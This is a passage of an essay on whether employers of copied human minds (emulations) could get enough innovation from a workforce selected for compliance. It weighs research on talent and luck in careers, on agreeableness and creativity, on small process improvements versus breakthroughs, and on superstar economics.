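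Simkin's model shows that citation counts alone can't separate talent from reputation, but it doesn't show that talent is unimportant. Nor does he claim that citations are completely random. He notes that 27 per cent of the winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, are on a list of the most-cited 0.93 per cent of mathematicians. That is far more than chance would produce, although the list leaves out Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

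Patents offer a better test, because an inventor has to persuade an examiner that the invention is new, and fame helps less with that. Michlbauer and Zwick followed 1,240 German inventors between 1978 and 2010. The quarter who got their first patent soonest after finishing their education later produced about 50 per cent more patents a year than the others, and those whose first patent was in the most-cited quarter produced about 20 per cent more.

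If cumulative advantage were responsible, the early winners should have pulled further ahead and received more resources from their employers. Instead, people with very productive early years tended to fall back towards the average, although those with a fast or highly cited first patent fell back more slowly. The early winners also didn't get more research time or more co-inventors later on, or work for larger employers. Michlbauer and Zwick conclude that the difference was mostly due to ability. They may be right, but the early winners were also less likely to leave their first employer by choice, so some of them may have found a workplace that suited them and stayed there.

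Success may also come in phases. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) argues that a constant factor such as *Q* can't explain how impact changes within a career, because a person's best works tend to cluster in one period. An employer that stores old states of a mind could go back to one from that period. That would help if the streak came from the inventor's state of mind, but not if it came from a topic the inventor has since exhausted.

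In the largest recent test, *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) studied programmers who publish packages of code on the website GitHub. They measured a project's impact by how many other packages came to depend on it. As in physics, a programmer's biggest success came at a nearly random point in their career, although slightly earlier than pure chance would predict.

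The study compared projects close together in a career with projects far apart to separate a lasting personal factor from momentum. If one success only raises the impact of the next few projects, the similarity in impact between projects should fall to zero as the distance grows, but if a lasting personal factor also matters, the similarity should level off above zero. The similarity levelled off at about 0.25, so the lasting factor explains about a quarter of the variance in impact.

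The source of momentum, the tendency for one project's impact to predict the next, was less clear. In the main analysis, the lasting factor explained only about a fifth of it, but Ibrahim and Zaki had to estimate some of the data for 2020 to 2022. When they dropped those estimates, the factor explained about a third of momentum in one half of the sample and all of it in the other. They also decline to call the factor ability, because on GitHub a programmer's visible identity and country affect how others judge the work.

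This evidence makes it likely that some people are persistently better inventors than others, and that luck explains most of the variation between single works. We don't know how much of the persistent difference would survive scanning, because nobody has moved a scientist to a new institution without the scientist's name, friends and reputation.

### How much does a good record say about ability?

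Even if the lasting factor is entirely in the brain, the pump firm still has to find the people who have it. Psychologists who design tests treat a score as a true value plus a random error, and Janosov and colleagues show that the logarithm of impact fits this model. Suppose a quarter of the variance in engineers' records for a single period comes from lasting ability and the rest from luck, and both follow a bell curve.

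The correlation between record and ability is then the square root of 0.25, or 0.5. The top 1 per cent of any bell curve average about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so engineers with the top 1 per cent of records average half that in ability, or about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. This is roughly the 91st percentile, and only about one in eight of these engineers is in the top 1 per cent for ability.

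More periods help because good and bad luck partly cancel out. Averaging over *n* periods leaves the variance due to ability at 0.25 but cuts the variance due to luck from 0.75 to 0.75/*n*.

| Periods in the record | Share of variance due to ability | Average ability of the top 1%, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 77% | 2.3 |
| 36 | 92% | 2.6 |

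With ten periods, about half of the chosen engineers really belong to the top 1 per cent. But the calculation assumes that luck in each period is independent. An engineer who spends ten years in a department funded by one early success has not had ten independent trials, so a longer record of that kind will make the firm more confident even though it adds little information about the engineer's ability.

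The GitHub data show the same benefit from long records. Ibrahim and Zaki split each career at random into two halves and compared the average impact of each. The correlation was 0.29 among programmers with at least three projects and 0.53 among those with at least ten. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of forecasting research, concludes that forecasts based on the *h*-index (the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each) have almost no reliability for researchers early in their careers. The problem would be worse if, as Hanson expects, employers eventually scan promising children, who don't yet have an *h*-index.

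### Could trial copies find the best inventors?

Copying offers a way around short records. Caplan suggested on Econlib that employers test a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives. He had ordinary work in mind, but the idea is better for choosing inventors than he made it sound. The pump firm could give each of 36 copies of a candidate a different problem, and use the same 36 problems for every candidate. All the copies would have the same equipment, and the judges wouldn't know whose work they were reading. One round would give the firm 36 trials per candidate, unaffected by a famous laboratory or a lucky early start, which is far better evidence than any study of real careers provides.

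The firm can test only people it has already scanned, and the first scans will probably destroy the brain, so it would still have to use ordinary records to decide whom to scan. Testing would still improve the selection considerably because, under the assumptions above, people with top records differ in true ability almost as much as everyone else does, with a standard deviation of 0.88 instead of 1. If the firm scanned a thousand people from the top 1 per cent on a single period's record, tested each with 36 copies and kept the best ten, those ten would average about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean in ability, compared with 1.3 for people chosen on the record alone.

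Peter McCluskey objects that Caplan's test works only if tasks are fairly uniform. This problem is much more serious for invention than for routine work, because breakthroughs are too rare to count in a trial of this size. By the estimates for physicists, if 36 copies of someone at the 99th percentile of *Q* each wrote one paper, there would be about a 31 per cent chance of at least one breakthrough. Most of the best candidates would therefore produce none. The firm would have to score the ordinary quality of the work and assume that the people who do good ordinary work also make the breakthroughs.

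Sinatra and colleagues give some support for that assumption. One great paper has little effect on *Q*, but ranking physicists by *Q* identified Nobel laureates better than ranking by total citations, most-cited paper or number of papers. However, the citations took ten years to accumulate. Emulations might think a thousand times faster than humans, but they would still have to run a new pump for years to find out how long its seals last.

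The problems will change too. Ibrahim and Zaki ranked the same programmers before 2020 and after the start of 2023, when AI coding tools had become widely available, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.30. The tools may not have caused the low correlation, since it was 0.40 for another group over a period before the tools existed, and short records make any such correlation look weaker than it is. Still, a firm that chose its inventors once and copied them for decades would be relying on a ranking that may not last.

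It could repeat the trials every few years with new problems. But someone would have to mark the answers, and if that is the chief engineer who likes the standard pump design, the copies that improve the design will get better marks than the one that says to scrap it. Making a copy's survival depend on the result would make this worse, because the copy would have a strong reason to give the safe answer.

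## Do innovators need to be disagreeable?

A copy that hides its best idea from a hostile examiner is no more useful to the pump firm than one that never had the idea. The split workforce is meant to solve this by including some people who would speak up anyway. This assumes that the best innovators need independence, and "independence" can mean at least four things.

Suppose an engineer at the pump firm thinks of a pump that works without seals. Having the idea takes originality. If the chief engineer rejects it and she keeps arguing for it, she shows persistence. If he tells her to drop it and she builds a prototype anyway, that is disobedience. If the firm lets her choose her own projects, she has autonomy and doesn't need to ask him.

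A firm can give autonomy to anyone, even a meek worker, because it is a feature of the job. Originality, persistence and disobedience depend at least partly on temperament, so the firm has to look for them when it chooses a template. Innovation always needs originality, and it needs somebody with the time to develop the idea. Persistence matters only if other people resist, and disobedience only if someone with authority forbids the work. A firm that gives the engineer autonomy therefore has much less need for her to disobey. If originality and autonomy are enough, the firm has no reason to put up with disagreeable people.

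### Having an idea and getting it used

Hunter and Cushenbery (2015), in *Is Being a Jerk Necessary for Originality?*, tested whether disagreeable people have more original ideas or are just better at getting their ideas used. In the first of two experiments, 201 students spent ten minutes alone typing ideas for a campaign to market their university's online campus, then had 20 minutes to produce a joint plan in groups of three. They also completed a personality questionnaire and a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. Disagreeableness here also covered egotism, aggression and hostility, according to Jarrett (2015) in *People low in agreeableness are particularly adept at selling their creative ideas*.

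Disagreeable students did no better than the others on the unusual-uses test, and the ideas they wrote down while working alone were no more original. But their groups used more of their ideas, especially when the other members were disagreeable too. A correlation with 201 people has a margin of error of about 0.14 either way, so a result near zero rules out a strong link between disagreeableness and originality but not a weak one.

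A group doesn't obviously benefit from favouring its pushiest member. If one member in three is disagreeable and temperament has nothing to do with originality, one of the other two will have the best idea two times out of three, so the group will often pass over a better idea.

In the second experiment, Hunter and Cushenbery controlled how the group behaved. Each of 291 students thought up ideas for a gift and shared them in an online chat with two supposed students, who were assistants following a script. Some assistants were encouraging ("that was a really interesting idea") and others dismissive ("that was a really boring idea"), according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Disagreeable Personality Can Help Get Original Ideas Noticed*. The students then suggested furniture for a dormitory room of the future, while the assistants made either original or dull suggestions.

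Disagreeable students' suggestions were more original than other people's only when the assistants were dismissive but had original ideas themselves. When the assistants were supportive and had original ideas, the disagreeable students' suggestions were less original than other people's. In Fortune's *The pros and cons of being the office jerk* (2015), Cushenbery said pushiness can backfire because supportive groups thought the pushy members were "going too far".

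A compliant workforce would probably most resemble the dismissive, dull groups, in which disagreeable students had no advantage. People selected for following instructions will tend to propose what the manual already recommends and object to anything else. The first experiment also suggests that disagreeable people would gain little in such a workforce, because they gained most among others like themselves, and a compliant workforce would contain few of those. However, the assistants in the second experiment were following a script, so nobody could persuade them. That experiment measured what students were willing to suggest, but the pump firm also needs to know what a real group would adopt.

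These were short tasks for students who had no boss and nothing at stake. If Hunter and Cushenbery split the 291 students equally among the four combinations of feedback and ideas, each group had only about 73, so chance could explain some of the pattern. The advantage may also fade with time. Vet Candy's *Being a selfish jerk doesn't get you ahead, research finds* (2020) reports a study by Cameron Anderson and colleagues, who followed people for about 14 years after college or graduate school. Disagreeable people had no advantage in gaining power, even in cut-throat organisations. Someone whose colleagues kept adopting their ideas would presumably gain some power, though the two aren't the same.

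### Agreeableness and innovation at work

Being agreeable seems to do little harm to innovation. *The Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Model and Innovation Behavior* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) combined 91 papers covering 32,786 employees and students. Agreeableness had a correlation of 0.12 with innovation (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.21), compared with 0.41 for openness. Squaring these correlations shows that agreeableness accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance in innovation and openness for about 17 per cent.

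So agreeable people report slightly more innovation than disagreeable people. But Zhu and colleagues included only studies in which people rated their own innovation, and 58 of the 91 samples came from China. The results for agreeableness also differed greatly from study to study, so the trait could still reduce innovation in some workplaces. Most of the innovations that ordinary employees report are probably small improvements, which may take less argument than a breakthrough.

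*Personal correlates of creative performance* (2026) avoids part of the first problem. It reviews 82 studies of workers, more than half of which relied on supervisors' ratings. Agreeableness was the only one of the five personality dimensions that the reviewers could not connect with creative performance. The average correlation with creative performance was 0.46 for openness and 0.39 for intrinsic motivation (doing work because it is interesting). The reviewers wanted more research on the less-studied traits, so their finding on agreeableness is closer to an absence of evidence than to proof that it has no effect.

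One study seems to support the stereotype of the difficult genius. In *Innovation and the 'Dark Side' of Personality*, Zibarras, Port and Woods (2008) gave 207 British workers two questionnaires, one about their potential to innovate and one about personality traits that cause trouble at work. Arrogant and manipulative people rated themselves as more innovative, while dependent people, who are eager to please and unwilling to act alone, rated themselves as less innovative.

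This is partly true by definition, because the innovation questionnaire gives credit for challenging other people's views and not conforming. The pattern also appears on a separate scale for motivation to change, but arrogant people may simply think well of themselves. In *Individual Differences and the Creative Process*, Nei and Nei (2015) gave American lawyers the same personality questionnaire and had colleagues and supervisors rate the lawyers' work.

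| Trait | Correlation with workers' own rating of their motivation to change | Correlation with others' rating of lawyers' creativity and innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Arrogant | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| Manipulative | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Dependent | −0.34 | −0.09 |

Arrogance and manipulation no longer show an advantage when other people do the rating. The comparison is imperfect, since the lawyers chose their own raters and drafting a contract isn't much like designing a pump. Still, Nei and Nei work for the company that publishes the questionnaire, so they had little reason to understate what it can predict.

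They also measured interpersonal sensitivity, a trait close to agreeableness. It correlated at 0.02 with creativity and 0.03 with a combined score for strategic planning, influencing and advocating. Sensitive lawyers were therefore about as good as insensitive ones at work that includes winning people over, where Hunter and Cushenbery found that disagreeable students did better.

Dependence is the trait closest to what Caplan's employer would select for. It is associated with less innovation in both columns, although −0.09 is within the margin of error. An employer can look for warmth without eagerness to please. Hanson read the research as showing that docile people tend to be less open, so a firm that selects for docility risks losing the trait most closely connected with innovation. A firm avoids that risk if it selects for both agreeableness and openness.

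Such people need not be common, because the pump firm needs only one template. If the two traits vary independently, one person in a hundred is in the top tenth for both. If the firm also wants someone in the top 1 per cent for inventive ability, and that too is independent, it is looking for one person in 10,000. An ordinary company could never fill a department with people that rare, but a population of a million engineers would contain about a hundred candidates for the template.

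An employer selecting for compliance would have good reasons to prefer agreeable people. Lab Manager reports that the psychologists Wilmot and Ones pooled 142 meta-analyses, covering more than 1.9 million people, and found that agreeableness had a desirable effect on 93 per cent of the variables they examined.

### Rule-breakers who start businesses

The evidence in favour of disobedience is stronger for business owners. In *Smart and Illicit*, Levine and Rubinstein (2016) used an American survey that has followed people since 1979, when they were between 15 and 22. In 1980 the participants answered questions about matters such as shoplifting, fighting, drug dealing and trouble with the police. Levine and Rubinstein built an index of rule-breaking from 20 of these questions and compared people who later ran incorporated businesses with salaried workers. They treat incorporation as a sign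 of serious entrepreneurship because limited liability is most valuable to owners who take large risks.

The future owners scored 0.2 standard deviations higher on rule-breaking than the salaried workers, and were twice as likely to have taken something by force. They also scored higher on a learning aptitude test. People who combined high aptitude with a history of rule-breaking were especially likely to start incorporated businesses, and their earnings rose more than other people's when they started one. Levine and Rubinstein quote Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who hacked telephone systems when he was young and thinks misbehaviour is partly responsible for creative thought.

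A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen owner would have broken more rules than a randomly chosen employee about 56 per cent of the time. An employer who used a criminal record to find innovators would learn very little from it.

Owning a business isn't the same as innovating, either. The median incorporated business had two employees in the year its owner began running it full-time, and some of the owners were doctors, lawyers and accountants. The owners were more likely than other people to have contributed to work that led to a patent application, but Levine and Rubinstein adjusted that comparison for rule-breaking, so it can't show that rule-breakers are better inventors. People who dislike taking orders also have a reason to start a business even if they have no new ideas.

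Many of these owners had been highly successful employees before they left. This is evidence against the view that rule-breakers can't work for anyone else, but it doesn't show that they would have stayed productive if they had been unable to leave. An emulation that belongs to its employer couldn't leave. If people like these owners quit to gain autonomy, an employer who stops them from leaving and still withholds autonomy may no longer get new ideas from them.

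### When does a good idea need someone to fight for it?

The experiments suggest that listening to agreeable people is a cheap alternative to hiring disagreeable ones. Cushenbery told The Statesman, Stony Brook University's student newspaper, that kind people may have excellent ideas but be more reluctant to share them in an unsupportive group. If the pump firm can provide a supportive group, it can copy an agreeable, curious engineer, let her choose her projects, and do without a disagreeable minority.

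But the assistants in the experiment lost nothing by being encouraging. The pump firm can't build every pump someone proposes, so even a friendly chief engineer has to refuse most ideas, and he will sometimes refuse a good one. An agreeable engineer may then give up on it too soon.

Suppose the firm receives 50 bad ideas for every good one. Each time managers hear an idea, they have a 20 per cent chance of accepting it if it is good and a 2 per cent chance if it is bad. Agreeable engineers give up after one refusal, while disagreeable engineers will present an idea up to five times. The firm will accept 20 per cent of the agreeable engineers' good ideas and 67 per cent of the disagreeable engineers' good ideas. It will also accept 2 per cent of the agreeable engineers' bad ideas and about 10 per cent of the disagreeable engineers' bad ideas. The repeated arguments are worthwhile if the profit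 from one very good pump covers the losses from many failures.

The firm could get the same benefit without anyone needing to be headstrong if it gave every rejected proposal five hearings, whoever wrote it. But the calculation depends on managers considering the idea afresh each time. If they have the same reason for refusing it at every hearing, neither the rule nor the arguing will help much.

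A compliant majority could create a need for disagreeable innovators. Hunter told Fortune that people are biased against original thinking, and added, "Sometimes you've got to be a jerk, because there's going to be resistance." Workers and managers selected to follow existing instructions might resist more than most, because a new design looks to them like a departure from orders. The firm would then need people who can persist through repeated refusals, partly because it selected everyone else to comply.

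How much a firm needs disagreeable innovators depends on who refuses their ideas. Compliant workers will build a new pump if the chief engineer tells them to, so the inventor has to persuade only the few people who give the orders, not a million workers, and the firm could select those few for openness. But if the chief engineer is also a compliant copy, loyal to a design that his own superiors approved, an agreeable inventor will probably stop when he tells her to. The firm would then get its new pump only from someone willing to build the prototype against orders.

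## How much innovation comes from everyone else?

Hanson argued in *The Myth Of Creativity* (2006), a Business Week column, that the innovations that matter most are the millions of small changes people make to everyday procedures. For example, a fitter at the pump firm finds that a casing goes together faster if she tightens the bolts in a different order, or a clerk drops a form that nobody reads. An inventor who builds prototypes against orders is worth the trouble if new designs bring in most of the value, but Hanson doubts that they do. If small changes make up most of progress, the split workforce gives freedom to the people who contribute less to it.

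### Hanson's case for small changes

Hanson says that inventions as important as the steam engine and the mobile phone are rare and that many people tend to make them independently, so losing one visionary would matter little. He also thinks people already come up with far more ideas for changes than anyone could try, and that the surplus is greatest for big ideas, which cost the most to pursue and bring the most glory. In his view, firms instead lack people who can pick out the promising ideas, tell the right colleagues about them and put them into practice.

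The history of oil refining partly supports him on independent invention. Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, traced nine processes for "cracking" heavy oil into petrol back to their original inventions. The first process had to stop every day or so for cleaning. In 1909 Joseph Adams, Jesse Dubbs and Carleton Ellis each thought of a continuous version, and Walter and Roy Cross followed in 1915. The next big advance depended much more on one man, Eugene Houdry, who devoted himself and his fortune to studying catalysts. His process went into commercial use in 1936. A group of oil companies then took about six years to invent a way around his patents, even though they knew from the start that catalytic cracking worked.

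Even where Hanson is right, having several people who could invent the same thing protects an economy better than it protects a firm. If the pump firm's visionary says nothing, the world gets the better pump a little later from somebody else, which is what the firm feared. Other inventors can make up for the loss of one visionary, but if employers everywhere copy only compliant people, those other inventors will be missing too.

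In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022), Hanson argues that better ways of spreading innovations have mattered more than better ways of creating them. He counts four jumps in the pace of innovation, which came with natural selection, human culture, farming and industry. Before farming, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming cut that to about 1,000 years and industry to 15. He attributes all four to better ways of passing improvements on, such as the networks through which European scientists shared techniques. Four events are a small sample, though, and Hanson says he is least sure what caused the industrial one. A reader also objected that copying and creating are hard to separate, because people introduce variations whenever they imitate.

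If spreading ideas is what counts, a compliant workforce has an advantage. The pump firm can teach one template the new bolt order, and the next morning a million fitters will use it without argument. But the fitter who discovered it has to tell someone first, or the firm loses the saving on all million fitters.

### What studies of factories found

DuPont gave the economist Hollander free access to thirty years of detailed cost records from several of its rayon plants. In *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965), he used them to separate the savings due to technical change from those due to larger scale, and found that technical change explained a very high proportion of the rise in productivity. He also compared different kinds of technical change and, according to Eric von Hippel's *Democratizing Innovation* (2005), found that minor changes produced about 80 per cent of the reduction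 in unit costs.

Enos's result is less extreme. He divided progress in refining into an "alpha" phase, from the invention to the first commercial plant, and a "beta" phase, in which firms improve the process until a better one replaces it. During the 1920s, refiners mostly improved and enlarged the continuous processes they already had. Enos judged these improvements as significant as the innovations on almost any measure except originality. This suggests a roughly even split of progress between the two phases.

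But his beta phase includes building larger units and adopting advances from other industries, as well as getting better at running the plant. Building a bigger furnace doesn't depend on a worker speaking up, so a compliant workforce would put only part of the value of small improvements at risk.

Tremblay (1998), in *Informal Thinkering*, looked for the innovation that comes from inside the plant. He spent five to ten days at each of nine paper mills in Canada and India, collected five to seven years of accounts from each, and interviewed staff for 20 to 30 hours per mill. He measured productivity as the value of output divided by the cost of inputs, both at constant prices. He also rated how often each mill made changes too small to appear in its books as investment.

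The ranking of mills by these unrecorded changes had a correlation of 0.85 with their ranking by productivity growth, compared with 0.62 for recorded capital spending. With only nine mills, the difference could easily be due to chance. Tremblay also made the ratings himself when he already had the mills' accounts, so he may have rated mills more highly if he knew they were doing well.

Tremblay's figures for growth with and without large projects are more useful. In the two best mills, productivity grew by 1.49 and 1.09 per cent a year. When he left out the years in which they installed major equipment, it grew about half as fast, by 0.78 and 0.53 per cent. A third mill modernised a paper machine with outside help and did little else. Its productivity rose by 0.37 per cent a year overall, but fell by 0.47 per cent a year when he excluded the modernisation.

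In *The Sources of Process Innovation in User Firms*, Bogers (2009) used a national innovation survey and his own questionnaire, which 413 people at Swiss manufacturing firms answered. He found that minor improvements to production methods were widespread, and that improvements made without formal research and development (R&D) had a very large effect on costs across the Swiss economy. About half of innovative Swiss firms did no R&D. The improvements didn't necessarily come from shop-floor workers, because the innovator in a small firm without a laboratory may well be the owner.

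These studies are also biased towards small changes. They measure how much cheaper or more productive an existing process became, so they leave out the value of a new product that makes the old one less important. For example, DuPont began selling nylon in 1939, but a study of the cost of making rayon would count nylon's contribution as zero. This is a serious omission for the pump firm, which is worried about a rival with a different pump.

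### Do breakthroughs depend on ordinary work?

Small improvements might also matter because breakthroughs could be impossible without them. The philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of mediocre people. In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested this idea by looking at whose work physicists cited. If great physicists built on the work of average ones, the best papers should often cite average physicists. But the best papers mostly cited a small group of eminent physicists, and so did papers of minor importance. The Coles suggested that physics might lose little if it had fewer physicists.

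Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, using papers published in 2003 across the natural, health and social sciences. In every broad field, highly cited papers cited other highly cited papers more often than moderately cited papers did. This supports the Coles, but it has the same weakness as their study, because citations partly follow fame.

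Scientists also use much more work than they cite, as MacRoberts and MacRoberts argued in *Testing the Ortega Hypothesis* (1987). They had found that the references in a sample of papers on the history of genetics covered only about 30 per cent of the influences evident in the text. A physicist who relies on a technician's well-made detector usually cites nobody for it. The citation studies are decent evidence that great papers don't depend on a mass of average papers, but they don't show whether great physicists need good technicians.

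The dependence is easier to see in industry. The cracking inventions took 11 years on average to reach a commercial plant, and often someone other than the inventor got them there. Two executives at the Texas Company developed Adams's idea, and the process is named after them. *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology* reports that fluid catalytic cracking, which Houdry's rivals developed, was no more profitable than existing processes when it appeared in 1942. Refiners realised its potential through fifty years of improvements, none as ingenious as the original idea.

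The fifty years of improvements depended on the original idea of the fluidised bed, which without them would have been worth little more than the processes it replaced, so it makes little sense to credit the value to either alone. Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation*, say that innovation needs close coordination between technical knowledge and market judgement, and that it doesn't move in an orderly line from one stage to the next. The pump firm's inventors would likewise need to hear from the people who install and repair the pumps.

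*One Process*, a post on the blog Reaction Wheel, models how far an improvement spreads. In the model, three technologies are built on a basic one, nine on those three and 27 on those nine. Improving one of the 27 affects only that technology, while improving the basic one affects all 40. If every technology gets one improvement, the basic technology contributes 28 per cent of the total effect and the outermost 27 together contribute 19 per cent, so a single deep change can outweigh many shallow ones. But the model assumes that the benefits pass automatically from one level to the next, and the post acknowledges that somebody has to do that work. For example, a better alloy makes a better pump only after an engineer has redesigned the casing.

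### The rule of tens

An industrial laboratory's records show how much ordinary activity surrounds one great success. Gilman (1991), in *Research Management Today*, describes the materials research centre he ran at the Allied Chemical Corporation, where an average of about 75 researchers worked over a decade. They had about 10,000 casual ideas, which led to:

- 1,000 written invention memos
- 100 patent applications, most of them successful
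- 10 commercially significant inventions
- 1 invention important enough to change an industry

Gilman calls this the "rule of tens", although he says the real progression was less neat and the factor at each step may be closer to eight. With a factor of eight, changing an industry would take about 4,000 ideas.

Using the rounder numbers, each researcher had about 13 ideas a year, and the laboratory took 750 researcher-years to produce its one great success. At that rate, a researcher with average luck and ability would have about a one-in-nineteen chance of producing such an invention in a 40-year career.

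These numbers fit Hanson's claim that ideas are plentiful, since nine in ten never reached a memo, but they don't show that the firm could safely lose some of those ideas. If compliance made researchers keep a random 30 per cent of their ideas to themselves, the laboratory would produce on average 0.7 industry-changing inventions per decade instead of one. If they kept back only the silly ideas, it would lose nothing. But compliant researchers are more likely to hold back ideas their superiors wouldn't like, and an idea that could change an industry has a good chance of being one of them.

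The pump firm could avoid this problem by putting all its researchers in the independent department. But Gilman's figures cover 75 professional researchers, so we can't use them to estimate how many good ideas the fitters would have had.

### What would compliance cost?

Let *B* be the share of innovation's value that comes from breakthroughs, and suppose the independent department makes all of them. Everyone else makes the small improvements, which are worth 1 − *B*. If selecting for compliance cuts those improvements by a fraction *d*, the split workforce loses

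*d* × (1 − *B*)

of the value of innovation, compared with a firm that lets everyone speak freely. Suppose *d* is 0.3. If *B* is 0.2, as the figure for rayon suggests, the firm loses 24 per cent. If *B* is 0.8, it loses 6 per cent.

The difference adds up over time. Suppose innovation would normally raise productivity by 1.5 per cent a year, about the rate in Tremblay's best mill. If a firm lost 24 per cent of its innovation each year, a rival that lost none would be about 19 per cent more productive after 50 years. If the firm lost only 6 per cent each year, the rival would be less than 5 per cent more productive.

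Unfortunately, *B* depends on where we draw the line between a breakthrough and a small improvement. *One Process* ranks the technical improvements in a set of data on glass-container production by size and finds no gap between large and small. Their sizes roughly follow a rule in which the second largest is half the size of the largest, the third is a third of the size, and so on. If a million improvements followed that rule exactly, *B* could be almost anything:

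| Improvements that count as breakthroughs | *B* | Loss if *d* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 largest | 20% | 24% |
| The 1,000 largest | 52% | 14% |
| The 100,000 largest | 84% | 5% |

For an employer, the useful version of *B* is the share of value that the independent department would produce, however the word is defined. That share depends on the department's size and on what its members can see. Ten thousand independent engineers could make 100,000 improvements between them, but they wouldn't notice the bolt order unless some of them assembled pumps.

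The formula also treats the two kinds of innovation as separate, which the refining evidence contradicts. If *B* is 0.8 but half the value of each breakthrough depends on later improvements by compliant workers, compliance cuts that half by 30 per cent too, and the total loss rises from 6 to 18 per cent. The formula could just as easily overstate the loss. If *B* is 0.2 but half the value of small improvements comes from bigger equipment and outside suppliers, the loss falls from 24 to 12 per cent.

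### Would compliant workers stop making improvements?

If Hanson is right that most innovation consists of small changes, a few star innovators are less valuable than the proposal assumes. But he also says that small changes don't require free-spirited self-expression, because people think of them naturally while doing routine work. He even thinks most people are inclined to be more creative at work than is productive. If he is right about this too, *d* could be close to zero, and the firm would lose little by selecting nearly everyone for compliance. It would also have less reason to have an independent department.

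No study in this literature measures *d* directly, because no employer has filled a factory with people chosen from a whole population for their docility. The nine paper mills offer an indirect hint, because unrecorded improvements were negligible in two of them. One required the managing director's approval for any change costing more than about 0.01 per cent of the value of its fixed assets. At the other, managers strongly discouraged informal changes, and neither mill paid for them. Workers with ordinary temperaments had nearly stopped making improvements, so management alone can push *d* close to 1.

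The best mill did the opposite. Continuous improvement was written company policy, and each year the mill ran 20 to 26 temporary groups of six to ten people, each with a specific project. It also had money available for small experiments. A compliant worker would fit in well there, since proposing improvements was part of the job. So *d* may depend more on what the firm tells its workers to do than on how willing they are to contradict it.

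The personality research allows a very rough estimate of the effect of temperament. Suppose the pump firm picks a template who is two standard deviations above average in dependence, or eagerness to please, and that workers' output of small improvements is lognormal with a σ of 1. If *r* is the correlation between the trait and the logarithm of output, the template's expected output is e^(2*r* − *r*²/2) times the average.

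The correlation of −0.09 between dependence and the lawyers' creativity would make *d* about 17 per cent, and the correlation of −0.34 from British workers' ratings of themselves would make it about 52 per cent. If the firm instead chose someone equally far above average in agreeableness, the correlation of 0.12 with self-rated innovation would imply 26 per cent more improvements than average. None of these studies counted improvements, so the calculation mainly shows that the effect depends on which kind of compliance the firm selects for.

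How long each copy runs would also matter. A fitter might notice something odd about the bolts on Monday and work out the reason on Thursday, but she couldn't do that if she were one of Hanson's one-day "spurs". The firm could ask each copy to write down its suggestions before it ends, but a copy that has only noticed the problem may not yet know that it has a suggestion to make.

Compliance would probably suppress suggestions that embarrass someone the most. An agreeable fitter will report a better order for fitting bolts because it offends nobody. If she realises that the inspection her supervisor designed catches no faults, she has to tell him so or go over his head. Dropping the inspection is a small improvement, but proposing it takes some of the independence that the firm selected for only in its inventors.

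## If minds can be copied, how few innovators would be enough?

Compliant workers may report a better bolt order, but the pump firm still needs inventors to design its next pump. Very good inventors are scarce today, and each can work only so many hours. A firm that could copy one would have as much of her time as it needed, but it might still be short of ideas, because a thousand copies of her would probably think of many of the same things.

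### Superstars and copies

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen gave two reasons why small differences in talent sometimes lead to enormous differences in pay. First, customers can't make up for low quality by buying more, since several mediocre concerts don't add up to a superb one. Second, in some trades one person can serve a huge market at little extra cost, as a singer does by making a recording. A singer who is slightly better than her rivals can then take most of the sales.

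Invention meets both conditions. Ten poor pump designs don't add up to a good one, and the firm can build any number of pumps from one drawing. The economist Paul Romer made the second point central to the theory of growth, and Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* illustrates it with a car factory. To double its output, a company has to duplicate the workers and machines, but it can reuse the car's design. So if one engineer's design saves a dollar more per pump than another's, the difference is worth $1,000 a year to a firm that makes a thousand pumps and $1 million to one that makes a million.

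Rosen's singer can sell copies of her work but cannot copy herself, a limit that emulation would remove. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson argues that copying would make the most skilled workers as plentiful as any others. Employers would still pay more for costly training, but hardly anything extra for unusual cleverness. Wages would become much more equal, although wealth might not. Employers would also use more of the workers who are expensive today, so Hanson expects more lawyers and fewer janitors.

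An hour of the world's best pump designer would then cost the firm about as much as an hour of an average one. Hanson's argument assumes that enough emulations agree to copy themselves and that they don't organise to avoid competing. A clan that limited its own numbers could keep its talent scarce and charge more for it, so the firm has a reason not to depend on a single clan, even the best one.

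### When copies have the same idea

Suppose one able engineer in five would think to question whether a pump needs seals. If the firm copies only one engineer, there is an 80 per cent chance that she won't question the need for seals, and a million copies of her might all go on improving them. If it copies ten different engineers, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will question the need for seals.

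Real copies would differ somewhat, because they diverge as soon as they start running. In a simple model that allows for this, each attempt at a problem has a quality score, and a person's scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation 1. Copies of the same template working on the same problem have scores with a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, the copies are as varied as unrelated people, and if ρ is 1, they all produce the same thing. The firm uses only the best attempt.

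Each score is then the sum of μ, a part that all the copies share and a part that belongs to one copy. The shared part has a variance of ρ and the individual part has a variance of 1 − ρ. Choosing the best copy can't improve the shared part, because every copy has the same one. On average, the best of *n* copies therefore scores

μ + √(1 − ρ) × *m*(*n*)

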